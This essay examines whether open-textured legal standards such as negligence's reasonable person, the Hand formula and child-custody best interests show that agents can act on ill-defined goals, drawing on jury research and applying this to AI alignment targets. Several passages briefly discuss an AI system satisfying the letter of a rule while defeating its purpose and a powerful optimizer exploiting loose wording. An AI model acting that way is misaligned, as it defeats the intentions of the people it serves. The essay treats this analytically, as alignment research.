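# Open-textured legal and safety standards as precedents for acting on ill-defined goals

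## Open texture, rules and standards

Courts and safety regulators routinely apply directives whose key terms nobody can define exactly. In a negligence case, a court decides whether the defendant took the care that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances. In a custody dispute, a judge decides what would be best for the child. British safety law obliges employers to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Legal theorists call such terms open-textured because cases will arise that even the most careful definition does not settle.

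These standards interest people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human intentions or values. Human values are also hard to define, and the standards look like evidence that people can act on a goal without first defining it.

### The objection and the reply

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment has no well-defined target. People disagree about what an AI system should pursue, and a single person's values often conflict. Even if everyone agreed on the kind of target, developers would still have to find out what people want and what each action would lead to. The target also changes over time, and AI systems may contribute to the change. People who deal with AI every day may slowly come to accept more independence in machines, which would alter the values they use to judge them.

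Versions of this objection have been around for years. Vinding (2018), in *Is AI Alignment Possible?*, argued that a precise description of every morally relevant being on the planet would not fit into a human brain, so nobody can have precise preferences about how all those beings should fare, only coarse and compressed ones. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) adds that values depend heavily on context and that contexts keep changing, which makes alignment unstable.

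The reply is that a judge could raise most of these complaints about "reasonable care", and judges decide negligence cases anyway. Caputo (2025), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, holds that judges and AI models face the same problem, since both must apply general language to situations that its drafters did not foresee. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, list the faithful application of broad principles to new circumstances among the things that law and alignment have in common. Written out in steps, the reasoning runs like this:

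1. The standards that courts and safety regulators apply are indeterminate: in some cases the standard and the facts together do not fix one right answer.
2. Deciders (jurors, judges, safety engineers, inspectors) nevertheless act on these standards tolerably well.
3. So indeterminacy alone does not make a goal unusable.
4. So an AI system might act on an indeterminate goal too. *(This is the step most in dispute.)*

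Step 2 is an empirical claim, but "tolerably well" is ambiguous. It might mean that decision-makers agree with one another or that their decisions turn out well, and a panel can agree on a bad decision. Step 3 claims only that vagueness is not fatal by itself, and one working example is enough to establish that. Großmann largely concedes this, accepting that people can build useful systems around inconsistent objectives, but adds that somebody must then keep making the normative choices.

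Problems arise when an AI system replaces a human decision-maker. Judges grew up among the people they judge, take one case at a time, and answer to higher courts. None of this may be true of an AI system. Nay (2023), in *Law Informs Code*, is optimistic, arguing that legal standards already let people convey vague goals to one another and extend them to situations nobody has specified. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) poses a dilemma for anyone who hopes that law will spare developers the problem of values. An AI system that optimizes for the letter of the law may act in a way that satisfies the wording but defeats the purpose. One that follows the spirit of the law has to work out that purpose through moral and social reasoning, which brings back the indeterminacy that the law was supposed to remove.

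This is a strong point against the hope of avoiding the problem of values. It is weaker against the precedent argument, which assumes that the indeterminacy stays and that deciders can live with it. The more serious worry for step 4 is the other half of the dilemma, which concerns what a powerful optimizer would do with the room that loose wording leaves. Such a system searches many possible actions for the one that scores highest on its target. Kolt and colleagues themselves present legal alignment as a lower bound that other methods must supplement.

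### Open texture

Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, introduced the idea of open texture in a 1945 paper called "Verifiability". He was arguing against a crude form of the view that a statement's meaning lies in how people could verify it. *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) reproduces his argument. Someone checks the statement "There is a cat next door" by opening the door and seeing a cat. Later the animal grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Neither the way speakers have used the word "cat" nor further facts about the animal settle whether it is a cat with extraordinary properties or a new species. Shapiro and Roberts generalize from this example and define a predicate as open-textured if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the word nor the non-linguistic facts determine whether the word applies.

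Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People use vague words such as "heap" and "pink" inconsistently, but a boundary can be stipulated, as when Shapiro and Roberts propose to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 meters. Gold's spectrum, by contrast, seemed to define "gold" with complete precision, yet a substance might one day pass every chemical test for gold and also give off a new sort of radiation. "Vagueness can be remedied by giving more accurate rules, open texture cannot," Waismann wrote. Drafters cannot write a rule for a case that nobody has thought of.

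The philosopher Simon Blackburn gives a less fanciful example, which Shapiro and Roberts also quote. The word "mother" caused no trouble as long as the same woman had to produce the egg and carry the child. Reproductive technology separated the two roles, and studying the old usage will not reveal which woman is the "real" mother.

Philosophers disagree about how far open texture extends. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) points out that Waismann attributed it to most empirical concepts, but not all. Many philosophers now exempt terms for natural kinds, such as "gold", because they expect science to discover their boundaries. This exemption is little help in law, because science will not discover the boundaries of "vehicle" or "reasonable".

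In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) gave the well-known example of a rule that forbids anyone to take a vehicle into the public park. An automobile falls in the settled core of the word "vehicle". Bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and airplanes fall in an unsettled fringe, which Hart called the penumbra. A judge can deduce what follows if roller skates count as vehicles, but cannot use logic to decide whether to count them.

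A judge can hide the choice by taking some features of an ordinary car (it runs on land, carries a person and propels itself) and treating them as the complete test. Hart objected that this test would ban a child's electric toy car from the park and allow bicycles, regardless of the rule's purpose. The US Supreme Court faced the same problem in *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), which Hart cites. It had to decide whether a ban on taking stolen vehicles across state lines covered an airplane, and held that it did not.

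Hart took up the phrase "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), and gave a reason for it more basic than the limits of language. Lawmakers have to make fresh choices when they apply rules "because we are men, not gods". They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so their own aims are partly unformed. The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet was worth the loss of cars and buses, but not whether it was worth the loss of a child's pleasure in an electric toy car, which they had never considered. When a toy car turns up, somebody chooses between the interests at stake, and that choice makes the original aim more definite. Guidance on interpretation reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the guidance also consists of general terms that need interpreting.

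If Hart is right, the question about toy cars had no existing answer that even a cleverer judge could have found. The same would hold for a value target, meaning whatever an AI system is built to pursue or respect as a representation of what people value. Some of what is missing from the specification would also be missing from people's values.

Hart and Waismann were probably not describing the same thing. Thornton (2023), in *Closing In on Open Texture*, argues that they were not, and traces the confusion to translation. The German original, *Porosität der Begriffe*, means "porosity of concepts", and the English phrase left out "concepts". Ben-Yami, in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about what anyone can know. The toy car seems to support Thornton's view, since it is an everyday object and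 the puzzle it raises is mostly about the purpose of the ban. Hart's version is the one that matters for the precedent argument, because courts see cases like the toy car far more often than cases like the gigantic cat.

### Rules and standards

Lawmakers can choose how much to leave open. Hart thought that a firm rule suits conduct such as killing, where very few circumstances change anyone's judgment. It suits care on the roads less well, because circumstances matter more there. Stopping, looking and listening is usually a small burden, but not when the car is carrying a man who is bleeding to death. *Discretion, Rules, and Law*, an article on child custody, describes how drafters who find it hard to write rules that will guide judges accurately usually give judges some discretion instead.

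In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) gives the economic account of this choice, distinguishing rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, as a speed limit does. A standard, such as "drive with reasonable care", gets its content afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what somebody did.

Rules usually cost more to create than standards, because someone must investigate the subject and settle the details in advance, but they usually cost less to use. Under a standard, each driver has to work out what reasonable care requires, and each court has to work it out again. Suppose a rule costs *D* more to write than a standard and saves *s* each time someone consults or applies it. Over *n* uses, the rule is cheaper when *n* × *s* is greater than *D*. If the extra drafting costs a million dollars and each use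 saves a hundred, the rule pays for itself after ten thousand uses. A rule on speeding would easily be used that often. Writing a rule in advance for a strange accident that may happen once in a generation is probably a waste of money, because the rule would be used too rarely.

A driver can read a speed limit off a sign, but has to guess what a standard requires or pay a lawyer for advice. Kaplow therefore expects people to follow the law more closely when it takes little effort or expense to find out what a rule requires.

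Critics often fault rules for being crude, because they catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. Kaplow separates crudeness from timing, which is whether the law's content is set before or after people act. A speed schedule set in advance is still a rule even if it varies with weather, road and type of vehicle, and a court that looks at only one or two features of an accident is applying a standard crudely.

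Rules and standards also become more alike over time. Hart observed that where courts treat earlier decisions as precedents, each decision on due care makes the standard more specific, much as a regulator's detailed rules would. A judge who applies "reasonable care" today therefore starts with many settled examples.

Nay in effect applies Kaplow's point about drafting costs to AI developers, who cannot assign a value in advance to every action in every situation. But the same reasoning favors writing rules for the kinds of decisions an AI system makes millions of times, so a workable value target would probably contain many rules, with standards for the rest.

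### Four sources of indeterminacy

Vague words are the most familiar source of uncertainty about how a rule applies, and the easiest to fix. English speakers are unsure whether roller skates are vehicles, and a city council can resolve this by adding a line to the bylaw. Something else, perhaps electric scooters, then becomes the borderline case, but the council has settled the one it cared about.

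Such a bylaw does not help when the values at stake have no common scale. A park keeper may know exactly how loud the electric toy car is and how much the child enjoys it, but still have no unit for comparing the child's fun with other visitors' peace, and more facts would not provide one. Hart said that in conflicts like this a decider can reach a reasonable compromise but should not expect a uniquely correct answer. Some answers are still clearly wrong, such as allowing a toy as loud as a jet engine.

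In other cases everyone agrees about the words and the values but cannot predict what will happen. Großmann describes an AI system that helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, work that is harmless as far as anyone knows. Later a new pathogen appears that depends on a closely related interaction, and the same work becomes useful for doing harm. Strictly speaking, there was a fact about how things would turn out, but the system could not have known it when it had to act, so in practice the decision was as open as the one about the toy car. Negligence law judges people on what they could have known at the time, and Großmann recommends judging AI systems the same way.

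Finally, decision-makers may disagree about how to read a directive. In his 1958 reply to Hart, Lon Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Frederick Schauer, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, calls this a gripping counterexample. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, so a judge who follows the rule's words will keep it out, while a judge who follows its purpose may well let it in. Neither judge has misunderstood English or got a fact wrong. AI models differ in a similar way. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that models interpret developers' written principles inconsistently, some more narrowly than others, and that this can affect which principle prevails when two conflict.

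Disagreement between judges does not prove that a standard left the answer open, because one of them may have made a mistake. Agreement can also mislead. Everyone in a country drives on the same side of the road, although either side would have worked. A high rate of agreement among jurors or judges therefore shows that a standard produces predictable decisions, but not that there was a right answer.

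## The reasonable person in negligence law

Negligence is the most common claim in tort law, the branch of law under which injured people seek compensation from those who wronged them. An injured person normally bears the loss. A negligence claim shifts it to whoever caused the harm by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Nobody has written a full description of this person. Courts reach verdicts anyway, partly because their procedure divides the question among several deciders and applies the open-textured standard only to the contested part.

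### From claim to verdict

American plaintiffs must show that they suffered an injury, that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. The judge rules on duty. This is seldom difficult because, as Jaeger explains in *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (2025), anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes others reasonable care. The jury usually decides breach, which is whether the defendant failed to take that care.

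Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the American Law Institute's 2010 summary of American tort law, the jury decides whether a defendant breached the duty of care when "reasonable minds can differ" about it. When they cannot, the judge decides, either before the trial or by taking the case away from the jury. For example, a judge would not ask a jury whether a driver may close both eyes for ten seconds on a highway. This rule uses expected disagreement as a working test of whether the standard has a settled answer, so jurors mostly see cases on which sensible people might disagree.

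Jurors get very little help in applying the reasonable person standard. Delaware's standard instruction tells them that negligence is the lack of the care that a reasonably prudent and careful person would exercise in similar circumstances. Jaeger (2021) points out in *The Empirical Reasonable Person* that nobody tells jurors whether to consider what most people do, what precautions cost, or something else, and that the judge may not be free to answer their questions. In a mock-jury study Jaeger cites, fewer than 40% of participants could afterwards pick out the correct definition of negligence in a multiple-choice question.

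A jury usually announces only who wins and the amount of any damages. One juror may think the defendant should have spent more on safety, while another thinks nobody in town behaves as the defendant did. They can agree on a verdict without noticing that they disagree about what reasonable care is. The verdict settles the dispute but sets no precedent, and an appeal court will normally uphold it if a reasonable jury could have reached it.

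*Reasonableness on the Clapham Omnibus* (Kneer, 2022) quotes the legal philosopher John Gardner, who said that the reasonable person exists to let the law "pass the buck" to standards that lawyers did not set. The *Restatement* defends the practice on the grounds that several minds are better than one and that jurors bring their community's values. But the standard does not depend on juries, since judges in England now decide nearly all negligence cases alone and give reasons.

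### The objective test

Courts compare the defendant's conduct with that of a generic careful person and disregard how hard the defendant tried. The usual illustration is *Vaughan v Menlove*, an English case of 1837. Menlove had built a haystack near the edge of his land. People warned him repeatedly that it might catch fire, but he did little to make it safer. It caught fire, and the blaze destroyed his neighbor Vaughan's cottages. Menlove argued that he had built and looked after the stack to the best of his limited ability. The court held him liable because he had not taken the precautions that "a man of ordinary prudence would observe".

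An objective test is easier to apply than a subjective one. The court could look at the haystack and the warnings without measuring Menlove's intelligence or working out what he had honestly believed about haystacks. The test also gave Vaughan the same protection he would have had if his neighbor had been cleverer.

The reasonable person standard makes some people liable for failing to do what they could not have done. Courts adjust the standard for some characteristics, comparing a seven-year-old with a reasonable seven-year-old, a blind person with a reasonable blind person, and a doctor with a reasonable doctor. They generally make no allowance for cognitive disability or inexperience. In *Burch v. American Family Mutual Insurance Co.* (1996), the Wisconsin Supreme Court applied the ordinary standard to a teenage girl with cerebral palsy who functioned at the cognitive level of a preschooler.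 In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent one, a comparison that lawmakers have since adopted for automated vehicles.

These adjustments follow no single principle, since the law allows for blindness but not for cognitive disability, though a person can help neither. But a judge who knows the list of adjustments can say which facts about the defendant belong to "the circumstances" without a theory of why they belong there.

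### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say what reasonable care consists of comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A barge had broken away from a pier in New York Harbor and sunk. Her owner had left nobody aboard, and a bargee could have called for help from nearby boats, which could have beached her safely. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three quantities: the probability that the barge would break away (*P*), the gravity of the resulting injury (*L*), and the burden of adequate precautions (*B*). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

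*B* < *P* × *L*.

Hand's court thought it was fair to require a bargee on board during daylight working hours in a crowded harbor where barges were constantly moving.

Suppose that without some precaution there is a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $50,000, or $500. The formula requires the precaution if it would remove the risk for $300, but not if it would cost $800.

*P* is the amount by which a precaution reduces the probability of loss, so the order in which precautions are considered matters. Suppose a $200 fence cuts the chance of a $50,000 loss from 1% to 0.4%. It saves $300 in expected losses, so the owner must put it up. A guard would then remove the remaining 0.4% for $250 but save only $200, so the owner need not hire one. Together, the fence and guard cost $450 and save $500, so a plaintiff's lawyer who presented them as a package could make the guard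 look obligatory.

The formula also leaves out who pays and who gets hurt. Jaeger notes that it doesn't require anyone to spend $500 to spare one neighbor an expected loss of $499, or to spare 499 neighbors an expected loss of a dollar each. *Rhode Island Hospital Trust National Bank v. Zapata Corp.* (1988) is one of the rare cases with usable numbers. A customer complained that its bank verified signatures on only a small random sample of checks. The bank won; examining every check would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few if any additional forgeries.

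Ernest Weinrib and other Kantian legal theorists object that this arithmetic treats the victim as a means to other people's savings. They think it is wrong to impose a significant risk on people who have not accepted it, however expensive the risk would be to remove. Their favorite authority is *Bolton v Stone* (1951). An exceptional hit sent a cricket ball over a fence whose top was seventeen feet above the pitch, and it struck Miss Stone on the road about a hundred yards away. The House of Lords found for the club because the chance of such an injury was so small. Lord Reid said that a court should consider how likely an injury was and how serious it might be, but not how difficult it would be to prevent. He added that if cricket could not be played on a ground without creating a substantial risk, it should not be played there at all.

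A later decision, *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* (1967), qualified this by holding that a defendant may be negligent for failing to remove a real but small risk if removing it would have been easy. Some theorists take a middle position and excuse a defendant only when the burden of a precaution would have far outweighed the risk it removed, which is close to the test of gross disproportion in British safety law.

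These readings of "reasonable" can give different answers on identical facts, even when the court knows the cost of the precaution and the probability and size of the loss. Under Hand's formula, the defendant may refuse the $800 precaution against an expected loss of $500. On the middle view, the defendant probably has to take it, because $800 is only modestly more than $500. Lord Reid would disregard the $800 and ask only whether a 1% chance of a $50,000 loss is a substantial risk.

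In practice, the numbers needed for the Hand formula are usually missing, and applying it requires putting a price on an injury. Jaeger quotes two tort scholars who differ on the formula's place in American law. Stephen Gilles wrote in 2001 that judicial opinions in most states treat this kind of balancing as authoritative, while Benjamin Zipursky wrote in 2015 that none of the fifty states defines negligence by the formula. The *Restatement* lists likelihood, severity and burden as the primary factors but does not call for multiplying likelihood by severity.

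### Custom, statutes and the rail crossings

Lawyers in negligence cases often argue about custom, meaning what other people do, because it gives the jury a starting point it can observe. If most farmers in the district ventilate their haystacks, a farmer who did the same has evidence of reasonable care, and one who did not has to explain why.

Industry custom does not bind the court, because a whole industry can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a gale off the New Jersey coast. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so they missed weather warnings that would have led them to seek harbor. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable practice, but held that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He wrote that some precautions are so important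 that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Statutes narrow the question further. In most American states, a person who breaks a safety statute without an excuse is automatically negligent, so the jury does not have to consider what a reasonable person would have done. New York's highest court took this approach in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), which concerned a buggy traveling at night without the lights that a statute required. But whether an excuse is accepted can depend on what was reasonable. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), the same court refused to treat two people as automatically negligent for walking along a highway with their backs to traffic, although a statute required pedestrians to face it, because traffic was light on the side they chose and very heavy on the other. A person who obeys a statute can still be negligent, for example by driving carelessly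 below the speed limit.

Oliver Wendell Holmes thought that courts should do more to specify what reasonable care requires. In *The Common Law* (1881), he observed that since King Alfred's time, statutes and decisions had been replacing the vague test of the prudent man with precise tests based on specific acts and omissions (quoted in Tobia 2018, *How People Judge What Is Reasonable*). He expected a judge who had seen many similar cases to know what care required and to stop asking juries.

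Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927). A train killed Nathan Goodman when he drove a truck onto a rail crossing where a building had blocked his view until he was almost on the line. His widow won before a jury, but the Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Holmes wrote that a driver who cannot be sure whether a train is near must stop and, if necessary, get out of the vehicle and look. He considered the standard clear and saw no reason to leave it to juries.

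The *Goodman* rule lasted seven years, until *Pokora v. Wabash Railway* (1934). Pokora, a truck driver, came to a crossing where boxcars on the nearest track hid the others. He stopped, looked and listened, heard no bell or whistle, and drove on, and a passenger train hit him on the main line. The lower courts followed Holmes and ruled against him because he had not got out. Justice Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the Supreme Court, explained that getting out could be useless or even dangerous. A driver would have to walk past the boxcars to see anything, and by the time he had walked back and started the truck, a train that had been out of sight could be at the crossing. The Court limited *Goodman* and sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Pokora had taken reasonable care.

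Kaplow's account of drafting costs suggests that a rule for rail crossings should have been worthwhile, since drivers crossed railways constantly and accidents were frequent. But frequency was not enough, because crossings differ in how many tracks they have, what blocks the view and how fast the trains run, and Holmes had based his rule on one kind. A longer rule could have covered boxcars but would still have missed other hazards, such as fog. After *Pokora*, judges could still decide the plain cases, such as a driver who never glanced at an open track, but they stopped treating one precaution as right for every crossing.

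### How people judge what is reasonable

When neither custom nor statute settles a case, the result depends on what jurors take "reasonable" to mean. Scholars argued for decades, with almost no data, about whether reasonable conduct is what most people do or what people ought to do.

Tobia ran three experiments to find out whether ordinary people equate what is reasonable with what is average or with what is ideal. Some participants estimated the average amount of something, and others gave the ideal amount, the reasonable amount or the "legally reasonable" amount. Reasonable amounts tended to fall between the average and the ideal. Participants put the average delay before a criminal trial at seventeen weeks, the ideal at seven and the legally reasonable delay at ten. For the time a customer has to return a product, the average was four weeks, the ideal six and the reasonable period five.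 Tobia concludes that reasonableness is a hybrid of what is common and what is good.

The same pattern may hold well beyond America. In *The Nature of Reasonableness*, Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,351 people with varying levels of legal expertise in Brazil, Colombia, Germany, India, Italy, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United States. They found a subtle common core to the meaning of "reasonable" across the languages and legal systems, although legal theorists often assume that the word is flexible and has no constant meaning.

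A common core is weaker evidence of agreement on cases than it may seem. Two people may both place the reasonable delay between the average and the ideal and still disagree by months, because they have different ideas of what is average or ideal. The results are also means over many respondents, so they don't show how much individual answers vary. And a juror in a negligence case has to judge conduct, for which there may be no number to estimate.

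Baumgartner and Kneer (2023), in *The meaning of 'reasonable'*, challenge the hybrid account in a different way. They trained a classifier on how adjectives are paired with positive and negative ones in ordinary writing, then used it to predict whether a word mainly describes or mainly evaluates. It classified "reasonable" as evaluative in most cases, grouping it with words of praise, but classified "careful", "ordinary" and "prudent" as descriptive, even though jury instructions use them almost interchangeably with "reasonable". They also cite work by Julian Nyarko and Sarath Sanga, which found that judges use "reasonable" in a hybrid way, while laypeople use it more to mean sensible or valid. If so, a judge and a jury can understand the same instruction differently.

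The two sets of results are easier to reconcile than they look. "Generous" is a word of praise, but how much someone must give to count as generous depends on what others give. "Reasonable" could likewise be evaluative but have a threshold that depends on common practice. Baumgartner and Kneer limit their conclusion to hybrid views as they operationalized them. Tobia (2026) reviews the accumulated studies in *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science* and still finds that they favor an intermediate standard over intuitive cost-benefit analysis or a demanding moral test.

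The evidence against cost-benefit analysis comes largely from experiments in which people decided negligence cases. In Jaeger's 2021 experiments, participants learned whether 10% or 90% of people in the defendant's position would have taken the missing precaution, and whether the precaution was worth its cost under Hand's formula. In the two experiments that compared these considerations, with 210 participants in total, judgments followed what other people would have done, and whether the precaution was worth its cost made no detectable difference.

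Information about custom might have overshadowed the costs, so Jaeger later ran five experiments without it. The 1,046 participants, American adults recruited online, each read one short case that stated the cost of the precaution, the probability of harm without it and the size of the loss. They then rated from 1 to 8 how far they agreed that the defendant had been negligent. The cheap precaution always cost less than the smallest expected loss, and the expensive one always cost more than the largest. Under Hand's formula, only the cost should therefore have affected the ratings, because changing the probability or the loss never changed which side of the inequality was larger.

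| Case | People | Cost of precaution | Probability of harm | Loss | What changed the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's method causes a landslide | 214 | $6 or $100,000 | 0.2% or 20% | $4,000 or $400,000 | Cost, probability |
| Cricket ball from an individual's field | 199 | $4 or $14,400 | 1% or 40% | $600 or $24,000 | Cost, probability, loss |
| Same, but a company runs the field | 209 | $4 or $14,400 | 1% or 40% | $600 or $24,000 | Probability |
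| Landslide, new values | 215 | $90 or $9,000 | 0.6% or 60% | $22,500 or $10,000 | Cost, probability |
| Same, with the arithmetic done for the reader | 209 | $90 or $9,000 | 0.6% or 60% | $22,500 or $10,000 | Cost, probability |

*In the last two cases the larger loss always went with the lower probability.*

Probability affected the ratings in all five experiments. In the first landslide case, raising it from 0.2% to 20% moved the average rating from 4.7 to 5.6, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost. Making the barn at the bottom of the hill a hundred times more valuable had no effect. Cost affected the ratings in every experiment except the one with a company as defendant. That exception could be chance, though earlier research also found that people hold companies to a higher standard than individuals.

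Some answers differed greatly from what the Hand formula would give. In the first landslide case, 44% of participants called the farmer negligent for not spending $100,000 to remove a 20% chance of losing a $4,000 barn, an expected loss of $800. In the first cricket case, 69% found negligence when netting cost $14,400 and would have prevented an expected loss of $6. Probability still influenced ratings in the last experiment, where the text stated which option the cost-benefit analysis favored, so bad arithmetic cannot explain the pattern. In that experiment, ratings fell below the midpoint only when the precaution was expensive and the harm unlikely, which is roughly when *Wagon Mound (No. 2)* would excuse a defendant.

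Jaeger calls the extra weight on probability a Kantian effect because it suggests that people object to significant risks as such. Jaeger also discusses a less flattering explanation. Psychologists have long known that most people prefer a 45% chance of losing $6,000 to a 90% chance of losing $3,000, although the expected loss is identical. Jurors may give probability extra weight because of the same aversion to likely losses, without holding any theory of equal freedom.

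The experiments also left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained, which matters more for the precedent argument. Cost, probability and loss together never accounted for more than about 21% of it, even though the experimenter had made the differences in them enormous. In the first experiment, participants said that all three facts had influenced them about equally, but the size of the loss had not influenced them. A rule that made jurors explain their verdicts might therefore not reveal what had influenced them.

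People also differ from courts in how they picture the reasonable person. In *How to make a reasonable person*, Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg (2026) wrote eleven short cases and listed five demographic facts, five preferences or traits, and five actions for each defendant. One defendant, Nadia, is a 34-year-old software engineer with red hair who shoots her abusive husband during an assault. In the first experiment, 150 people rated how relevant each fact was to the outcome, how much the defendant could control it, and how normal it was. In the second, 200 people answered questions about a reasonable person in the same situation, with 50 assigned to each question.

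Most participants seem to have started from the defendant and made few changes. They kept 59% of the facts and marked only 6% as things that would be different in a reasonable person, and 95% of those were actions. They tended to keep normal facts and were least likely to keep abnormal and controllable ones. When asked directly what kind of person a juror should imagine, participants rated a generic reasonable person 68 out of 100, compared with 55 for one who shared a demographic feature with the defendant and 52 for one who shared a trait. The preference for a generic person fits the ruling in Menlove, but participants were sharply divided on whether to adjust the standard for a given feature, with answers clustered at the two ends of the scale.

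A third group said what they would change about the defendant to prevent the harm. Their choices correlated strongly (0.84) with what others said would be different in a reasonable person. So participants largely pictured a reasonable person as the defendant without whatever led to the injury, which is easy to do once they know the outcome.

The law forbids judging a defendant's care by the outcome. Care is supposed to depend on what the defendant could have foreseen. In three experiments using a version of *The T.J. Hooper* and a medical malpractice case, Kneer found that people judged the same decision, made on the same information, to be less reasonable when it ended in harm. An older experiment by Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski (1995) shows how large such effects can be. When participants had to decide in advance whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, 24% said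 that it should. When others learned that the flood had happened and had to decide whether the city had been negligent in not paying, 57% said that it had.

Most researchers treat the influence of outcomes on judgments of reasonableness as a bias to correct. Kneer argues that people who judge by outcomes are using the ordinary concept of reasonableness correctly, and that lawmakers have wrongly assumed that jurors share the legal one. The practical effect is much the same either way. Because every negligence trial follows an injury, knowing the outcome pushes all the jurors in the same direction. This can make them agree more with one another while taking them further from the standard they are supposed to apply.

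### How often judges and juries agree

The classic figures on how often judges and juries agree come from the University of Chicago's jury project in the 1950s. Researchers asked trial judges across the United States how they would have decided the cases before their juries. Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel published the results in *The American Jury* (1966). In about 4,000 civil trials, judge and jury agreed on liability 78% of the time. In 12% of the trials the jury found for the plaintiff and the judge would not have, and in 10% the reverse was true. Juries were therefore only slightly more likely than judges to find for the plaintiff, although they awarded about 20% more money on average.

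Judge and jury would have agreed in about half the trials if each had tossed a coin, so 78% agreement is well above chance but well short of unanimity. It is also an imprecise measure of agreement on reasonable care. Some of the disagreements must have been about which witness to believe or what caused the injury, which could make the figure too low. But judge and jury also heard the same lawyers present the same evidence, which could make it too high, since a second trial of the same dispute might have gone differently.

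Juries can agree more often than individuals do, partly because each jury pools twelve opinions. In the cricket case where 69% of participants found negligence, two people picked at random would agree only 57% of the time. If panels of twelve found for the plaintiff only when at least seven members started out on that side, about 87% of panels would find negligence, and two panels would agree 77% of the time. The assumption that early majorities prevail is plausible, since Kalven and Zeisel found that in criminal trials the side with a majority on the first ballot won about nine times in ten.

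Pooling helps less when opinion is closer to even. In the landslide case where 44% found negligence, two individuals would agree 51% of the time and two panels would agree 64% of the time. It also does not correct an error that most people share. If knowing the outcome turns a 24% minority into a 57% majority, a panel of twelve will usually follow the majority.

### Which disputes reach trial

Trials are a biased sample of disputes because most negligence claims settle, and the ones that do not are unusually hard to predict. George Priest and Benjamin Klein explain why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984), building on a simple model of settlement.

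Let *D* be the damages at stake, *p* the plaintiff's estimate of the chance of winning, and *q* the defendant's estimate of the same chance. Going to trial costs the plaintiff *c* and the defendant *k*. A trial is worth *pD* − *c* to the plaintiff, who will accept any settlement above that. The defendant expects a trial to cost *qD* + *k*, and will pay any settlement below that. The two amounts leave no room for a deal only if

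(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *c* + *k*.

With $100,000 at stake and costs of $15,000 on each side, the parties go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning is more than thirty percentage points higher than the defendant's. When the facts and the standard point clearly one way, two experienced lawyers are unlikely to differ by that much. If both think the plaintiff has a 90% chance, any payment between $75,000 and $105,000 leaves both sides better off than a trial, and they settle. Large gaps tend to appear in disputes near the line between care and negligence, where each side can honestly expect to win.

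Priest and Klein also concluded that, if both sides have equal stakes, plaintiffs should win about half of the disputes that go to trial, whatever the legal standard. The evidence supports this prediction less well than the rest of the model. Plaintiffs in medical malpractice trials, for example, win far less than half, perhaps because doctors have reputations to protect and will fight weak claims that other defendants would settle.

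The judge's screen and the parties' settlements therefore both remove plain cases, and the 78% agreement rate comes from the cases that are left. Suppose that only 50 of every 1,000 claims reach a jury, and that judge and jury would have agreed on 98% of the other 950. Agreement across all 1,000 claims would then be 97%. The 98% is only illustrative, since nobody has put the settled claims before both a judge and a jury, but the true figure is very likely higher than 78%. Counting the many acts that never lead to a claim, such as stopping at a red light, would raise it further.

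Settlement is an imperfect sign that people agree about what counts as reasonable care. Some parties settle because they cannot afford a trial, and some injured people never claim because the loss is too small to interest a lawyer. A defendant who was careful, judged only by what was foreseeable, may also pay because both lawyers correctly predict that a sympathetic plaintiff with a terrible injury would sway the jury.

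## The best interests of the child

When separated parents cannot agree on who should bring up their child, courts in the United States, England and many other countries decide according to what would be best for the child. In England and Wales, the Children Act 1989 makes the child's welfare the court's "paramount consideration". Trustees and other fiduciaries owe a comparable duty to the people who depend on them, and some writers would impose one on AI systems too.

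The best-interests standard is harder to apply than the negligence standard. A negligence jury decides whether a particular past act was careful enough, while a custody judge compares two parents and tries to predict how the child would do with each. The judge must pick the better option even when both are good or both are poor. Because nobody learns how the child would have done with the other parent, judges may learn less from experience than one would expect.

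### Mnookin's analysis

In the classic critique, *Child-Custody Adjudication* (1975), the American legal scholar Robert Mnookin concluded that judges usually cannot know what they would need to know to apply the standard as written. He reviewed the argument in *Child Custody Revisited* (2014) and stood by it.

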